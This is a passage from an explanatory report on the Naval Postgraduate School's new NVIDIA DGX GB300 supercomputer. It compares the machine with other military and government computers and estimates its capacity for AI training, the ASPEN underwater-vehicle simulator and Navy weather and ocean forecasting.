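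Flyer also has NVIDIA GPUs, but the Air Force has not published their number. The blog post mentions 186,000 "processors", which almost certainly means CPU cores. If they are similar to Blueback's cores, at about 45 gigaflops (billion operations a second) each, they would provide 8.4 of Flyer's 8.7 petaflops. Only about ten H100s, the NVIDIA GPU that many AI clusters have used since 2023, would provide the remaining 0.3 petaflops. Flyer would need about 180 H100s to match the school's FP8 speed. It could have more GPUs if they are a type with weak FP64 performance, but it is probably a conventional simulation machine with a small AI section.

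None of these systems seems to beat the DGX GB300 at AI arithmetic, so "the military's fastest disclosed AI computer" would have been a defensible headline. But this comparison uses theoretical peak speeds, because neither the school nor the Navy has published AI test results for these machines.

### What counts as "the military's"

Even that narrower claim depends on which organizations count as part of the military. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory, a research center in Massachusetts, for the Department of Defense. The laboratory's TX-GAIN supercomputer ranked 150th in the TOP500 in June 2026, ahead of Carpenter, with a measured speed of 13.39 petaflops.

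TX-GAIN is also well ahead of the DGX GB300 in 8-bit arithmetic. The TOP500 lists it with H100 GPUs and 99,216 cores. That total fits 318 computers, each with two 24-core CPUs and two H100s of 132 blocks, or 636 GPUs in all. The laboratory has said there are more than 600. An H100 of this type has a peak of at least 1.67 petaflops in dense FP8, so together they should reach about 1,060 petaflops, roughly three times as much as the DGX GB300. The two systems are almost level if each uses its fastest format, which is 4-bit for the DGX GB300 but 8-bit for TX-GAIN, because the H100 cannot do 4-bit arithmetic.

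TX-GAIN is probably better at many separate jobs than at one huge one. It connects its computers with 100-gigabit Ethernet, which is slow for a supercomputer and may help explain why it achieved only 32% of its theoretical peak on the HPL benchmark.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for several federal agencies, announced an NVIDIA system in 2024 that it rated at one exaflop of 8-bit arithmetic. If that figure is for sparse arithmetic, as NVIDIA's figures often are, the dense speed would be about 500 petaflops, which is also more than the school's 360. Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE do a lot of military research, but their staff are civilians who work for outside institutions, so whether their computers count as "the military's" depends on the definition.

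The largest omission is the Department of Energy, which designs and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. One of its weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore in California, has El Capitan, the second-fastest computer on the TOP500. El Capitan reached 1,809 petaflops on HPL, about 176 times the speed of Blueback's CPUs. It uses the same MI300A chips as Blueback and has 45,000 of them, based on its core count.

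El Capitan is also far ahead for AI. According to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), it leads HPL-MxP with 16.7 exaflops. HPL-MxP is a version of the test that does most calculations at lower precision and then refines the answer. El Capitan's measured speed is 46 times the theoretical FP8 peak of the DGX GB300.

The table gives theoretical peaks for AI arithmetic in dense petaflops.

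| System | GPUs | FP8 | Fastest format | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX GB300 | 72 | 360 | 1,080 (FP4) | 576 |
| Blueback, GPU part | 128 | 251 | 251 (FP8) | 680 |
| TX-GAIN | about 636 | at least 1,060 | at least 1,060 (FP8) | over 2,000 |
| El Capitan | 45,000 | 88,000 | 88,000 (FP8) | 240,000 |

Public information about classified machines is also limited. The Air Force has disclosed little about Raven beyond its name, and the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, does not publish the size of its computers. The June 2026 list gives the owner of two American systems, Roxy (8.1 petaflops) and PupMaya (7.5 petaflops), only as "Government". Both date from before 2021, and a government agency willing to list them may well have faster machines it has not listed. The Military Times headline does not limit its claim to unclassified or disclosed machines.

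### Research and "operational" computers

Owen told Seck in the interview that the Defense Department's supercomputing center in Vicksburg is for operational use, while NPS concentrates on research and on improving the models.

HPCMP instead describes its purpose as giving computing power to the department's "scientists and engineers", according to DVIDS, the military's media service. DefenseScoop's *Navy’s powerful new supercomputer Nautilus is officially open for DOD use* (2023) reported that the Navy had opened Nautilus to as many as 4,000 users, largely in science and technology or in research, development, test and evaluation. The Vicksburg center that Owen singled out belongs to the Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, and the TOP500 lists the field of both CATT and Onyx as "Research".

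Owen's description fits the Navy's center in Mississippi somewhat better. The Naval Meteorology and Oceanography Command operates the center and gets a significant share of its computing power there, according to the U.S. Navy. So some of the work there is the kind of routine forecasting Owen had in mind, run on the same machines that researchers use.

NPS manages the DGX GB300 itself and can give priority to its own students and faculty, whereas an HPCMP system serves thousands of users across the armed services.

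## What can students and researchers do with it?

Researchers with the whole DGX GB300 to themselves could train a small language model from scratch in about a week, or adapt a much larger one in minutes. They could also run some of the largest models available for download. Training a model to rival the best commercial ones would take the machine centuries. Many student projects need only a good laptop or the school's older machines.

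### Training a model from scratch

A simple rule gives the approximate amount of arithmetic needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition with every parameter to produce the model's output. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

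Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes 4.2 × 10²² operations. The machine's peak in dense 16-bit arithmetic is about 180 petaflops. Meta reported reaching 38% to 43% of its chips' peak when it trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on older NVIDIA hardware. At 40%, the machine would run at 72 petaflops and finish the training in about a week.

| Job | Operations | Time on the whole machine |
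|---|---|---|
| Adapt a 70-billion-parameter model with 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 10 minutes |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 7 days |
| Repeat the training of GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 50 days |
| Train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 116 days |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 44 years |
| Repeat the training of Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 220 years |

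The research group Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the largest training runs have probably grown since. The 15-trillion-token job is roughly the training Meta gave its smallest Llama 3.1 model. Even small commercial models now get so much training that the school would struggle to match it. Doing most of the work in 8-bit arithmetic could cut these times by up to half.

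The school's list of uses includes "large-scale foundation model training on operational datasets". A foundation model is a general model that developers later adapt to particular tasks. Using the whole machine for a month, researchers could train one with about 40 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens, following the common guideline of 20 tokens per parameter. That is as much text as 6 million long books, so researchers may run out of data before they run out of computing time. Recordings from sonar, radar and other sensors are a more plausible source of that much data than naval documents.

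Smaller experiments suit a shared machine better. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would take about eight hours on one of the 18 compute trays. A student could start the run in the evening, look at the results in the morning and try a different design.

### Running large models

Some open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, have about a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters fill 0.5 terabytes. The four GPUs in one tray have more than twice that much memory. The whole machine could in principle hold about 40 copies, but the actual number would be lower because the GPUs also need memory for each user's conversation.

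Memory speed sets the limit for a single reply:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ data read per token

One tray can read 32 terabytes a second. If the model uses all of its trillion parameters for every token, it has to read 0.5 terabytes per token, which limits it to 64 tokens a second. Spreading the model over all 72 GPUs would raise the limit to about 1,150, but the real speed would be well below that because the GPUs would spend time exchanging data.

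Most very large models consist of many sections, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A trillion-parameter model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token reads only 20 gigabytes each time, so one tray could theoretically produce 1,600 tokens a second. The model still needs the full 0.5 terabytes of memory because any expert may be needed for the next token.

In the first example, reading the parameters takes about 470 times as long as the arithmetic for one reply. One tray could therefore work on hundreds of replies at once before arithmetic became the bottleneck.

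NVIDIA advertises a 50-fold gain in "AI factory output" for this hardware over its older Hopper chips. The company gets that number by multiplying a tenfold gain in speed for each user by a fivefold gain in output per megawatt, so each user would see replies arrive 10 times as fast, not 50. The figures are projections, and they compare 4-bit arithmetic on the new system with 8-bit on the old one.

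### An in-house chatbot

The first use the school described was its own chatbot. Randolph Pugh, a retired Marine colonel who then led the school's AI task force, told Martin in 2025 that the machine should be able to train and run "our own NPS GPT". His main argument was privacy, since questions and documents would stay on the school's equipment.

The machine could easily run such a chatbot. One or two trays would probably be enough to serve a hundred people waiting for replies at the same moment, even with a very large model. Training it from scratch would make little sense, because an adapted open-weight model would almost certainly be better. The school has not said which model it would use. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and CNBC reported in January 2025 that the Navy had told its members not to use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

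NPS GPT would also have competition. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Navy was preparing further trials of a separate prototype, DoN GPT. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its personnel access to commercial models. A local chatbot would be most useful for work that those services do not allow, such as changing the model's parameters or studying what happens inside it. The school's launch announcement in July 2026 did not mention NPS GPT.

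### Language models for planning and intelligence

Fine-tuning, which means adapting an existing model, is probably the most practical kind of training on the school's list. Researchers continue training the model on a much smaller set of examples, such as past operation orders, until it learns their format and vocabulary. The 70-billion-parameter job in the table needs about 1.1 terabytes of memory by the standard method, and two trays could finish it in an hour and a half.

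Low-rank adaptation needs even fewer computing resources. The software leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to each table of parameters. Each correction is the product of two smaller tables. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192, which has 67 million entries, the smaller tables could be 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Together they have 262,144 entries, or 0.4% as many. Many students could train their own versions of the same model this way.

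Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model facts that change, such as where ships are. It is usually better to find the relevant documents and give them to the model with each question, which requires no training. The larger obstacle for intelligence work is data, much of which is classified. The school also lists training on synthetic data, meaning artificial examples, as a way around "classified, sparse, or denied datasets". These examples can teach a model the form of a report or the outline of a rare vessel, but the model will also learn any mistakes in the program that generated them.

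### Tactics, logistics and network defense

The school plans to train several AI agents together on fleet tactics, including by self-play, in which a red team and a blue team improve by fighting each other repeatedly. This kind of training can require more computing for the simulation than for the neural networks. In 2018 OpenAI trained agents for the video game Dota 2 on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores, and the CPUs mostly ran the game. The DGX GB300 has only 2,592 CPU cores, so it is well suited to self-play if the simulated battle runs on GPUs, but much less so if researchers use older military simulations written for CPUs.

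Captain Owen also suggested to Military Times that the machine could be used for logistics, such as distributing "beans, bullets" and other supplies. Raw speed is of limited help in planning routes, because the number of possible routes grows so quickly as stops are added. A supply ship with 20 stops can visit them in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. A computer that checked a million billion orders a second would need about 40 minutes to check them all, but with 25 stops it would need almost 500 years. Planners instead rely on methods that find good routes without checking every one, and these often run on ordinary computers. The machine could be more useful for testing a plan against thousands of simulated storms, breakdowns and port closures.

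Owen also proposed models that look for threats in network traffic. The whole machine could train a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of traffic records in a little over two hours. Limiting false alarms would be harder. If a network handles 100 million connections a day and the model wrongly flags one in a thousand, analysts will face 100,000 false alarms a day. Reducing that number requires good examples of real attacks, which are scarce.

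### Safety and robustness

The school lists "AI safety, robustness, and adversarial resilience training for contested environments". The emphasis seems to be on systems that keep working when an enemy tries to fool them. For example, an attacker might change a few details of an image so that a model classifies a warship as a fishing boat.

In adversarial training, the standard defense, the computer searches for the small change to each training image that would mislead the model most, then trains the model on the altered image. If each search takes ten steps, and each step takes about as much computation as ordinary training on that image, a model that normally trains in a day would take about 11 days. Extra computing power shortens that time, though a model that resists one kind of attack may still be misled by another.

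The machine is also a good place to test models before the Navy uses them. One tray running the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example could answer 10,000 test questions, at 1,000 tokens each, in about half an hour if it worked on 100 at a time. Researchers would also have the model's parameters, so they could look inside the model for the cause of a failure. Companies that sell access to their models over the internet rarely allow this.

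### ASPEN, a simulated ocean

The best-documented project for the machine is ASPEN (Advanced Simulation for Planning and Enhanced Navigation), a simulator for uncrewed underwater vehicles. MITRE built it to replace some of the Navy's expensive tests at sea, according to the *Technology Transfer Package*, and gave the software to NPS. ASPEN is a digital twin, a computer model that matches a real object or place closely enough for people to experiment on the model instead.

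ASPEN has physics models of four real vehicles, including the REMUS 100, a torpedo-shaped craft of about 30 kilograms that the Navy uses for surveys and mine hunting. The simulated waters include Narragansett Bay in Rhode Island, Dabob Bay in Washington State and New York's East River. The software builds them from maps of the seafloor and from ocean data, which it stores as a three-dimensional grid. The *Technical Architecture Guide* describes a cycle that normally repeats 60 times for each simulated second:

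1. The program looks up the temperature, salinity and current at each vehicle's position.
2. The guidance software compares that position with the next waypoint and sets the steering.
3. The physics model adds up the forces on the vehicle from its propeller, drag, buoyancy and the current.
4. From the forces, the program calculates the vehicle's new speed, position and orientation.
5. It updates the simulated sensors, adding random errors like those of real instruments.

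Suppose a vehicle heads north at 1.5 meters a second through a current that flows east at 0.5. In each cycle it moves 2.5 centimeters north and drifts 0.8 centimeters east. After ten minutes it has gone 900 meters north but is 300 meters off course. To stay on course, it has to point about 19 degrees west of north, which cuts its northward speed to 1.4 meters a second and uses more of its battery for the same distance.

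A student could write rules for this or train an AI agent to do it with reinforcement learning. The agent starts by steering more or less at random, receives a score for reaching the waypoint with little energy, and gradually favors the choices that score well. ASPEN has the basic connections for this training, but students must design the agent and the scoring themselves.

An AI system that learns by trial and error needs many attempts. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Simulation & AI Train UUV Swarms for Autonomous Undersea Warfare* (2025) describes more than 20,000 simulations, followed by a test of four cooperating underwater vehicles. ASPEN can simulate 10 to 20 vehicles in real time on one GPU, so it could run two to five such missions at once. If each mission lasted an hour, 20,000 of them would take between five and fourteen months. With 72 GPUs of the same speed, they would take two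 to six days.

It is uncertain whether ASPEN will run that well on the DGX GB300. The *Hardware Guide* warns of "compatibility unknowns" on the DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop computer, because it has an Arm processor instead of the x86 type found in most PCs. The DGX GB300's Grace CPUs are also Arm processors, but the guide does not repeat the warning for them. ASPEN also depends on Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, which officially requires GPUs with special circuits for tracing rays of light. NVIDIA's A100 and H100 data-center chips lack these circuits, and the Blackwell Ultra appears to as well.

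The school has other GPUs with these circuits, so it could simulate the ocean on those and train the agents on the DGX GB300. NVIDIA recommends a similar division, with DGX machines for training, separate computers for simulation and small Jetson computers on the vehicles.

ASPEN's control screen was also unfinished when the *ASPEN Demo Playbook* came out, before the machine arrived. The screen still had to be connected to the simulator and showed invented data, which the playbook calls "indistinguishable from a live connection". The playbook tells presenters to address accuracy by mentioning the physics software and the more than 37 parameters for each vehicle, but neither shows how closely a simulated vehicle matches a real one. MITRE has an indoor pool in Massachusetts for such comparisons, and one of the 25 projects in *Thesis Topics* is to train an agent in ASPEN, put it on a real BlueROV2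 vehicle and measure how much worse it does than in simulation.

*OceanSim* (2025), an academic simulator, also builds on Isaac Sim and uses GPUs to generate realistic sonar data. ASPEN's advantages for NPS are that it comes with models of vehicles the Navy uses and that students can run their first simulations within two to four weeks.

### Who gets to use it

Students and faculty can share the machine with approved partners, including government organizations, operational commands, laboratories and some companies. If the roughly 2,100 resident students and faculty were the only users and shared it equally, each would get about 300 hours a year on one GPU.

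Demand will be much more uneven than that. Perry McDowell, who leads the school's simulation work, told MeriTalk that students start on their own computers, move up to Dell clusters with four GPUs each, and use the DGX GB300 only for the biggest problems. For a single thesis with ASPEN, the *Hardware Guide* recommends a gaming laptop that costs $4,000 to $5,000.

The Naval Postgraduate School has not published rules for allocating time on the machine or said how it evaluates proposed projects. The closest public example is the Digital Trident AI Challenge, a 2025 competition for research funding. The school chose seven of 38 proposals based on technical merit, use of applied AI, collaboration between disciplines, relevance to military operations and likely impact. It may use the same criteria for the machine, but none of them covers whether a project needs 72 GPUs. One winner is designing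 aircraft maintenance software that works without a network, so the final product has to be small.

The school also has not said what classification of data the machine may process. It is part of the NPS.edu network, which suggests unclassified work. Before the machine arrived, Pugh told MeriTalk that the school was still working out how to divide its more advanced hardware between environments "from unclassified to secret and above". The NPS Foundation says equipment from an earlier gift can run in both unclassified and classified environments, but this does not establish whether the DGX GB300 can. The classification limit will determine how much of the intelligence and tactical work on the school's list can use real data.

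Published results from the machine are hard to find so far. The student project the school publicized around the launch was Odyssey, an AI tool that Marine Captain Kyle Hicks built for managing complex projects. Schehl (2026) described it in *AI in Action* five days before the machine went into service.

### A new degree and teaching material

The school's first master's degree in artificial intelligence started in the same month as the machine. The degree takes one year, half as long as the existing master's in computer science, and has 21 courses, according to DefenseScoop. Applicants need a background in computer science and can be US officers, officers from allied countries or civilian employees of the Defense Department.

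The courses cover deep learning, computer vision, robotics, attacks on AI systems and responsible use, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Launches New Master's in Artificial Intelligence Focused on Warfighter Needs*. Students finish with a thesis, a practical project or specialized electives, depending on what their sponsoring command wants.

The first class is small. *Naval Postgraduate School Unveils AI Master's Degree Program* (Edwards, 2026) reported in May that it had 20 sailors and Marines, but Military Times reported 11 students in July without explaining the difference. Naval Information Forces, the Navy command that sponsors the class, is identifying jobs in which graduates can help units adopt AI and explain its limits. Graduates should start reaching the fleet in 2027.

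NVIDIA's Deep Learning Institute serves a much larger group by giving faculty ready-made teaching kits that they can add to courses in any department. In GovCIO Media's *NPS Launches First New NVIDIA AI Supercomputer in US Military*, Owen says the kits help the school stay current as techniques change. The kits also teach students to work with NVIDIA's products. For senior leaders, the school has a three-day course on running organizations that use AI. About 400 people have taken it since 2022.

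### Does using AI improve judgment about it?

The officers at the launch argued that AI makes human judgment more important. Owen, quoted by Nextgov, wants future leaders to understand AI technologies well enough to "evaluate their limitations, apply them ethically and employ them responsibly". Admiral Paparo told students that their advantage would come from "the judgment, experience and leadership that machines cannot provide", but also that AI would shorten response times. These two points are in tension, because an officer with seconds to decide has little chance to question a recommendation.

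Mathias Kolsch, a computer scientist at the school, told MeriTalk that to understand the purposes and limits of machine-learning algorithms, "you have to use them". An officer who has trained a ship-recognition model and seen it fail on photographs taken in fog has a better idea of what to ask a contractor who promises 99% accuracy.

None of them cited evidence that such training improves decisions, but some exists. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulated task. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, which leveled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers might behave differently. If the pattern holds for officers, a year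 of building and testing models should help, while a short introduction could leave some of them more trusting of AI than before.

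## Can it improve the Navy's weather and ocean forecasts?

The DGX GB300 could help improve the Navy's forecasts, mainly by training AI weather models. It could also run physics-based research models, although its weak 64-bit arithmetic would slow many of them. The Navy's daily forecasts will still come from other computers. Those forecasts already use much finer grids than the 50-kilometer ones Captain Owen mentioned at the launch.

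A forecasting model calculates the weather at points on a grid, and the grid spacing is the distance between neighboring points. Owen told Military Times that the machine would give better predictions for "very localized operations" than grids of about 50 km. But the Navy's global weather model, NAVGEM, has had a spacing of about 19 km since April 2020, and it was at 31 km before that, according to the U.S. Navy. NAVGEM is now part of a larger system that also covers the ocean, sea ice and waves, which Metzger, Allard and colleagues (2024) describe in *U.S. Navy Earth System Prediction System (ESPC) Development from R&D to Operations*. Its approximate grid spacings at the equator are:

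| Forecast | Atmosphere | Ocean and sea ice | Waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, 16 days ahead | 19 km | 4.5 km | 14 km |
| Weekly, 45 days ahead (2020 version) | 37 km | 9 km | – |

The Navy also has a regional model for tropical cyclones, COAMPS-TC. It uses nested grids, with a fine grid inside a coarser one, and the fine grid follows the storm's center, according to the Naval Research Laboratory's *COAMPS-TC Tropical Cyclone Prediction System* (2022). The innermost grid has a spacing of about 4 km.

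A spacing of 50 km is more typical of climate models, and Owen mentioned climate in the same answer. But the broader point is sound, because a model needs several grid points to represent a feature. A 19 km grid therefore handles anything narrower than about 100 km poorly, including thunderstorms, sea breezes and the wind in a narrow strait.

### How a physics-based forecast works

NAVGEM and COAMPS-TC calculate the weather from the laws of physics:

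1. The software combines the latest observations with the previous forecast to estimate the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind at every grid point.
2. At each point, the model works out how fast each of these quantities is changing.
3. It multiplies the rate of change by a short time step and adds the result to the current value.
4. It repeats the calculation from the new values until it reaches the end of the forecast.

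Suppose one point is at 15°C, the next point, 3 km to the west, is at 18°C, and the wind blows from the west at 10 meters a second. The temperature rises by 1°C per kilometer toward the west, so the wind warms the first point by 0.01°C a second. After a ten-second step, its temperature is 15.1°C.

The model uses approximate formulas for anything smaller than the spacing between its grid points. On a 19 km grid, it has to estimate the average effect of thunderstorms between the points. On a 3 km grid, it can simulate the larger storms directly, which is the main reason forecasters want such fine grids.

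### The cost of a finer grid

Halving the grid spacing doubles the number of points from west to east and again from north to south. It also halves the time step, because the calculation becomes unstable if air crosses more than about one grid space per step. With a jet stream of 100 meters a second, that limits the step to about 500 seconds on a 50 km grid and 30 seconds on a 3 km grid. Each halving therefore takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as much computing, even with no extra vertical levels. In general:

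increase in computing = (old spacing ÷ new spacing)³

Refining a forecast grid from 50 km to 3 km requires 278 times as many columns of air and 16.7 times as many time steps, or about 4,600 times as much computing. A forecast that took one minute would take more than three days. Going from the Navy's current 19 km grid to 3 km would require about 250 times as much computing.

These figures are for the whole globe, but local operations need only a local grid. A square of 900 by 900 km has 90,000 columns at 3 km spacing, compared with about 204,000 for the whole Earth at 50 km. Even with the shorter time steps that the finer spacing requires, the local forecast takes only about seven times as much computation as the global one.

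The drawback is that weather enters the square from outside. At 50 km an hour, air from the edge reaches the middle in nine hours. According to the Naval Research Laboratory's *Navy Earth System Prediction Capability (ESPC)* (2024), NAVGEM supplies the conditions at the edges of the Navy's regional models. An error in its global forecast therefore soon spoils the local one.

### How AI models forecast the weather

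An AI weather model learns from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. The usual training data is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of several decades of weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The AI model learns to take the state of the atmosphere at one time and predict the state six hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

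A 16-day forecast takes 64 of these six-hour steps, while a physics-based model with a 28 km grid would need about 5,000. With fewer steps, rounding errors have less chance to build up, and they are usually small compared with the AI model's other errors. AI weather models can therefore use the DGX GB300's fast low-precision circuits.

The machine is powerful enough to train an AI weather model quickly. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, one of the best-known, for about four weeks on 32 of Google's own chips, with a combined peak of about 9 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. The machine in Monterey has 20 times that peak, so it could do the same training in about a day and a half if it were equally efficient.

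The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) adapted GraphCast for its own AI model, AIGFS, which it put into daily use in December 2025. AIGFS produces four 16-day forecasts a day on a 28 km grid, according to NOAA's *What is Project EAGLE?* NOAA's *Change Log* reports that AIGFS predicts large-scale weather patterns and hurricane tracks significantly better than the agency's physics-based model, the Global Forecast System (GFS). It also uses "a fraction of computational resources", according to the agency's announcement, which WeatherNation reprinted as *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

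Google DeepMind has a more specialized model for hurricanes. In a preliminary comparison for the 2025 Atlantic season, Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, found that its five-day forecasts missed the storm's position by about 305 km on average, compared with about 670 km for the GFS. McNoldy also considers it one of the best at predicting a storm's strength, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). In October 2026, the model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana. The 2025 sample is small because the season had only five hurricanes, three of which reached Category 5, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

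### Extreme and fine-scale weather

AI models have often made storms too weak, partly because of how developers score them in training. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing winds of 40 meters a second to one and leaving the other calm. The usual score is the sum of the squared errors, so lower is better. A forecast that picks one town scores 0 if it is right and 40² + 40² = 3,200 if it is wrong, for an average of 1,600. A forecast of 20 meters a second in both towns always scores 20² + 20² = 800, which is better on average, even though neither town can get winds of that speed.

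Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a storm forecast in the wrong place counts as an error both where the forecast put it and where it actually occurred. NOAA changed the scoring of AIGFS to counter the problem, and an update in July 2026 significantly improved its forecasts of cyclone intensity and rain. Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model partly on the recorded positions and strengths of thousands of real storms.

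Forecast errors are harder to fix for storms stronger than any in the training data. In a 2025 study, Qiang Sun and colleagues trained an AI weather model, FourCastNet, on data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. It forecast ordinary weather as well as a version trained on all the data, but could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast such storms there with some skill, so it had learned something from strong storms in other basins. A physics-based model does not need examples of similar storms, because it uses the same equations for all storms.

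Fine-scale data is also scarce. The reanalysis behind most global AI models has a grid of about 30 km, so the models have no examples of smaller features. *NOAA Research develops AI-powered weather forecast model* (Baker, 2025) describes HRRR-Cast, an experimental NOAA model that learns from a physics-based model of the United States with a 3 km grid. Because the Navy operates mostly at sea, it would need similar data for the oceans. It is funding research on AI forecasts with grid spacing of less than 1 km, according to MIT-MSEAS's *Machine Learning Downscaling Capability for Environmental Forecasts*.

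Physics-based models will therefore still be needed to produce training data and to estimate the current weather, which an AI forecast uses as its starting point. A National Weather Service spokesperson told CBS News that NOAA's AI models draw on information from the traditional models and are not meant to replace them.

### Forecasting the ocean

The Navy needs to know the temperature of the water far below the surface because it affects sonar. Sound travels faster in warm water and bends toward colder water, which can leave zones where a submarine is hard to hear. Since 2024 the Navy's daily forecast has included internal tides, waves inside the ocean that can move layers of water up and down by about 100 meters.

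Metzger and colleagues report skill in predicting ocean eddies up to six weeks ahead, which helps planners choose areas for exercises. Temperature errors are largest around the thermocline, the layer where the water cools quickly with depth. This layer is also important for sonar, so it would be a useful target for research at the school.

AI ocean forecasting is less advanced than AI weather forecasting. In October 2026 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) presented a prototype that predicts the atmosphere, waves, sea ice and surface ocean together (*Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS*). Randolph Pugh of NPS told Martin that the Navy also needs predictions for the water below the surface and for the seabed. The school could train an AI model on output from the Navy's own ocean model, which has a fine grid.

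### A simulated cyclone

The school's web page about the machine has a picture from a study of how tropical cyclones suddenly strengthen. Soonpil Kang, then a postdoctoral researcher at NPS, did the work with Frank Giraldo, a mathematician at the school, and Seth Camp of NVIDIA. They ran it on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, and published it more than a year before the school's machine launched.

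Rapid intensification typically means that a storm's winds increase by about 30 knots (15 meters a second) within 24 hours. It is hard to predict because it depends on processes in individual clouds as well as on the surrounding weather. *A GPU-accelerated simulation of rapid intensification of a tropical cyclone with observed heating* (Kang, Giraldo and Camp, 2025) describes adapting an atmospheric model called xNUMA to run on GPUs. The aim was to simulate rapid intensification at high resolution without an enormous amount of computing.

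The simulation covered an area of 800 by 800 km, up to a height of 20 km, for six hours. It started from an idealized vortex with winds of 21.5 meters a second. Condensing water vapor releases the heat that drives a cyclone, and the researchers took this heating from radar measurements that aircraft made in Hurricane Guillermo in 1997. They tried grid spacings of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 km.

At every grid spacing, the storm's peak wind, averaged around the center, rose by more than 20 meters a second. The results were nearly the same at all spacings finer than 2 km, which suggests that a 2 km grid is enough for this measure. The highest wind at any single point still varied with the grid spacing.

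The researchers supplied the heating from measurements, but a forecaster would have to predict it, so this was not a forecast. The model also had no clouds or rain of its own and no surrounding wind. Kang and colleagues plan to add rain and to start from the observed state of a real storm.

Four NVIDIA A100 GPUs completed each time step in 0.536 seconds, 10.4 times as fast as 128 CPU cores, which took 5.563 seconds. The GPUs used 4.84 times less energy, assuming all the chips drew their maximum power. NCSA's *Modeling Rapid Intensification of a Tropical Cyclone with GPUs* gives the speedup as only about five times, but that figure seems to be the energy saving.

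Even on four GPUs, the simulation ran slower than the real storm. Each step covered half a second, so simulating the six hours on the 2 km grid would have taken about 6.4 hours. The team also ran larger versions on up to 256 GPUs. *Accelerating Simulations of Tropical Cyclones using Adaptive Mesh Refinement* (2024), which Giraldo co-wrote, describes another way to save time: using the finest grid only where the storm needs it. If a 0.5 km grid covered only the central 200 by 200 km and a 4 km grid covered the rest, the model would have a thirteenth as many columns as with a 0.5 km grid everywhere.

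### Would it run well in Monterey?

Kang and colleagues did all their speed tests in 64-bit arithmetic, the DGX GB300's weak point. The most demanding part of their code reached up to 12.3% of an A100's measured peak, or about 0.9 teraflops (trillion operations a second). Each GPU in Monterey has a 64-bit limit of about 1.4 teraflops, so it could run that part at most 1.5 times as fast as an A100, a chip from 2020. The Monterey GPU's memory is about five times as fast as the A100's, but much of that extra speed would go unused.

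The outlook is much better with 32-bit numbers. The machine has a 32-bit peak of about 6 petaflops, 60 times its 64-bit speed, and each number takes half as long to read from memory. A 32-bit version of the code could in principle run about ten times as fast on each of its GPUs as the 64-bit version does on an A100. The storm that took four GPUs 6.4 hours would then take about 40 minutes on the same number of GPUs.

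Research suggests that 32-bit arithmetic is precise enough for most of a weather model. ECMWF switched its main forecasts to 32-bit arithmetic in 2021 and used the computing time it saved to add vertical levels to its ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. The Naval Research Laboratory has tested 32-bit arithmetic in NEPTUNE, the Navy's next global model. In *Development and Evaluation of the NEPTUNE Prediction System*, Doyle, Reinecke and colleagues report a simple test of air flowing over a mountain. The 32-bit results became more accurate as the grid became finer, but their accuracy improved more slowly than with 64 bits.

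Going down to 16 bits is much riskier. Models use the Kelvin scale, on which 15°C is 288.15, and near that value the standard 16-bit format can store only multiples of 0.25 degrees. In the earlier example, the wind warms a point by 0.1 degrees per step. The computer would store the starting temperature as 288.25, add 0.1 and round the result back to 288.25, so the air would never warm up. Programmers can reduce the problem by storing only the difference from a reference temperature, as xNUMA already does, or by tracking rounding errors and adding them back later, but these methods require careful changes to the code. The 4-bit format behind the machine's headline speed is far too crude for this.

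### From research to daily forecasts

Giraldo's work has already influenced the Navy's plans. NEPTUNE is named partly after NUMA, the Giraldo model from which xNUMA developed, as Doyle, Reinecke and colleagues explain in *The Navy's Next-Generation NEPTUNE Modeling System*. NEPTUNE can run on CPUs or GPUs. The Naval Research Laboratory's *NEPTUNE* (2022) shows it with an 8 km global grid. In tests at 13 km, its five-day forecasts were about as good as those of the GFS.

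Turning NEPTUNE into a daily forecast has taken much longer than the Navy expected. In 2019 DVIDS reported that it would be operational in 2022, and the laboratory later planned to hand over the global version in 2024. The laboratory expected a version linked to the ocean model in about 2026, but *The US Navy Earth System Prediction Capability (Navy ESPC)* (Rushley, Allard and colleagues, 2025) gives 2028.

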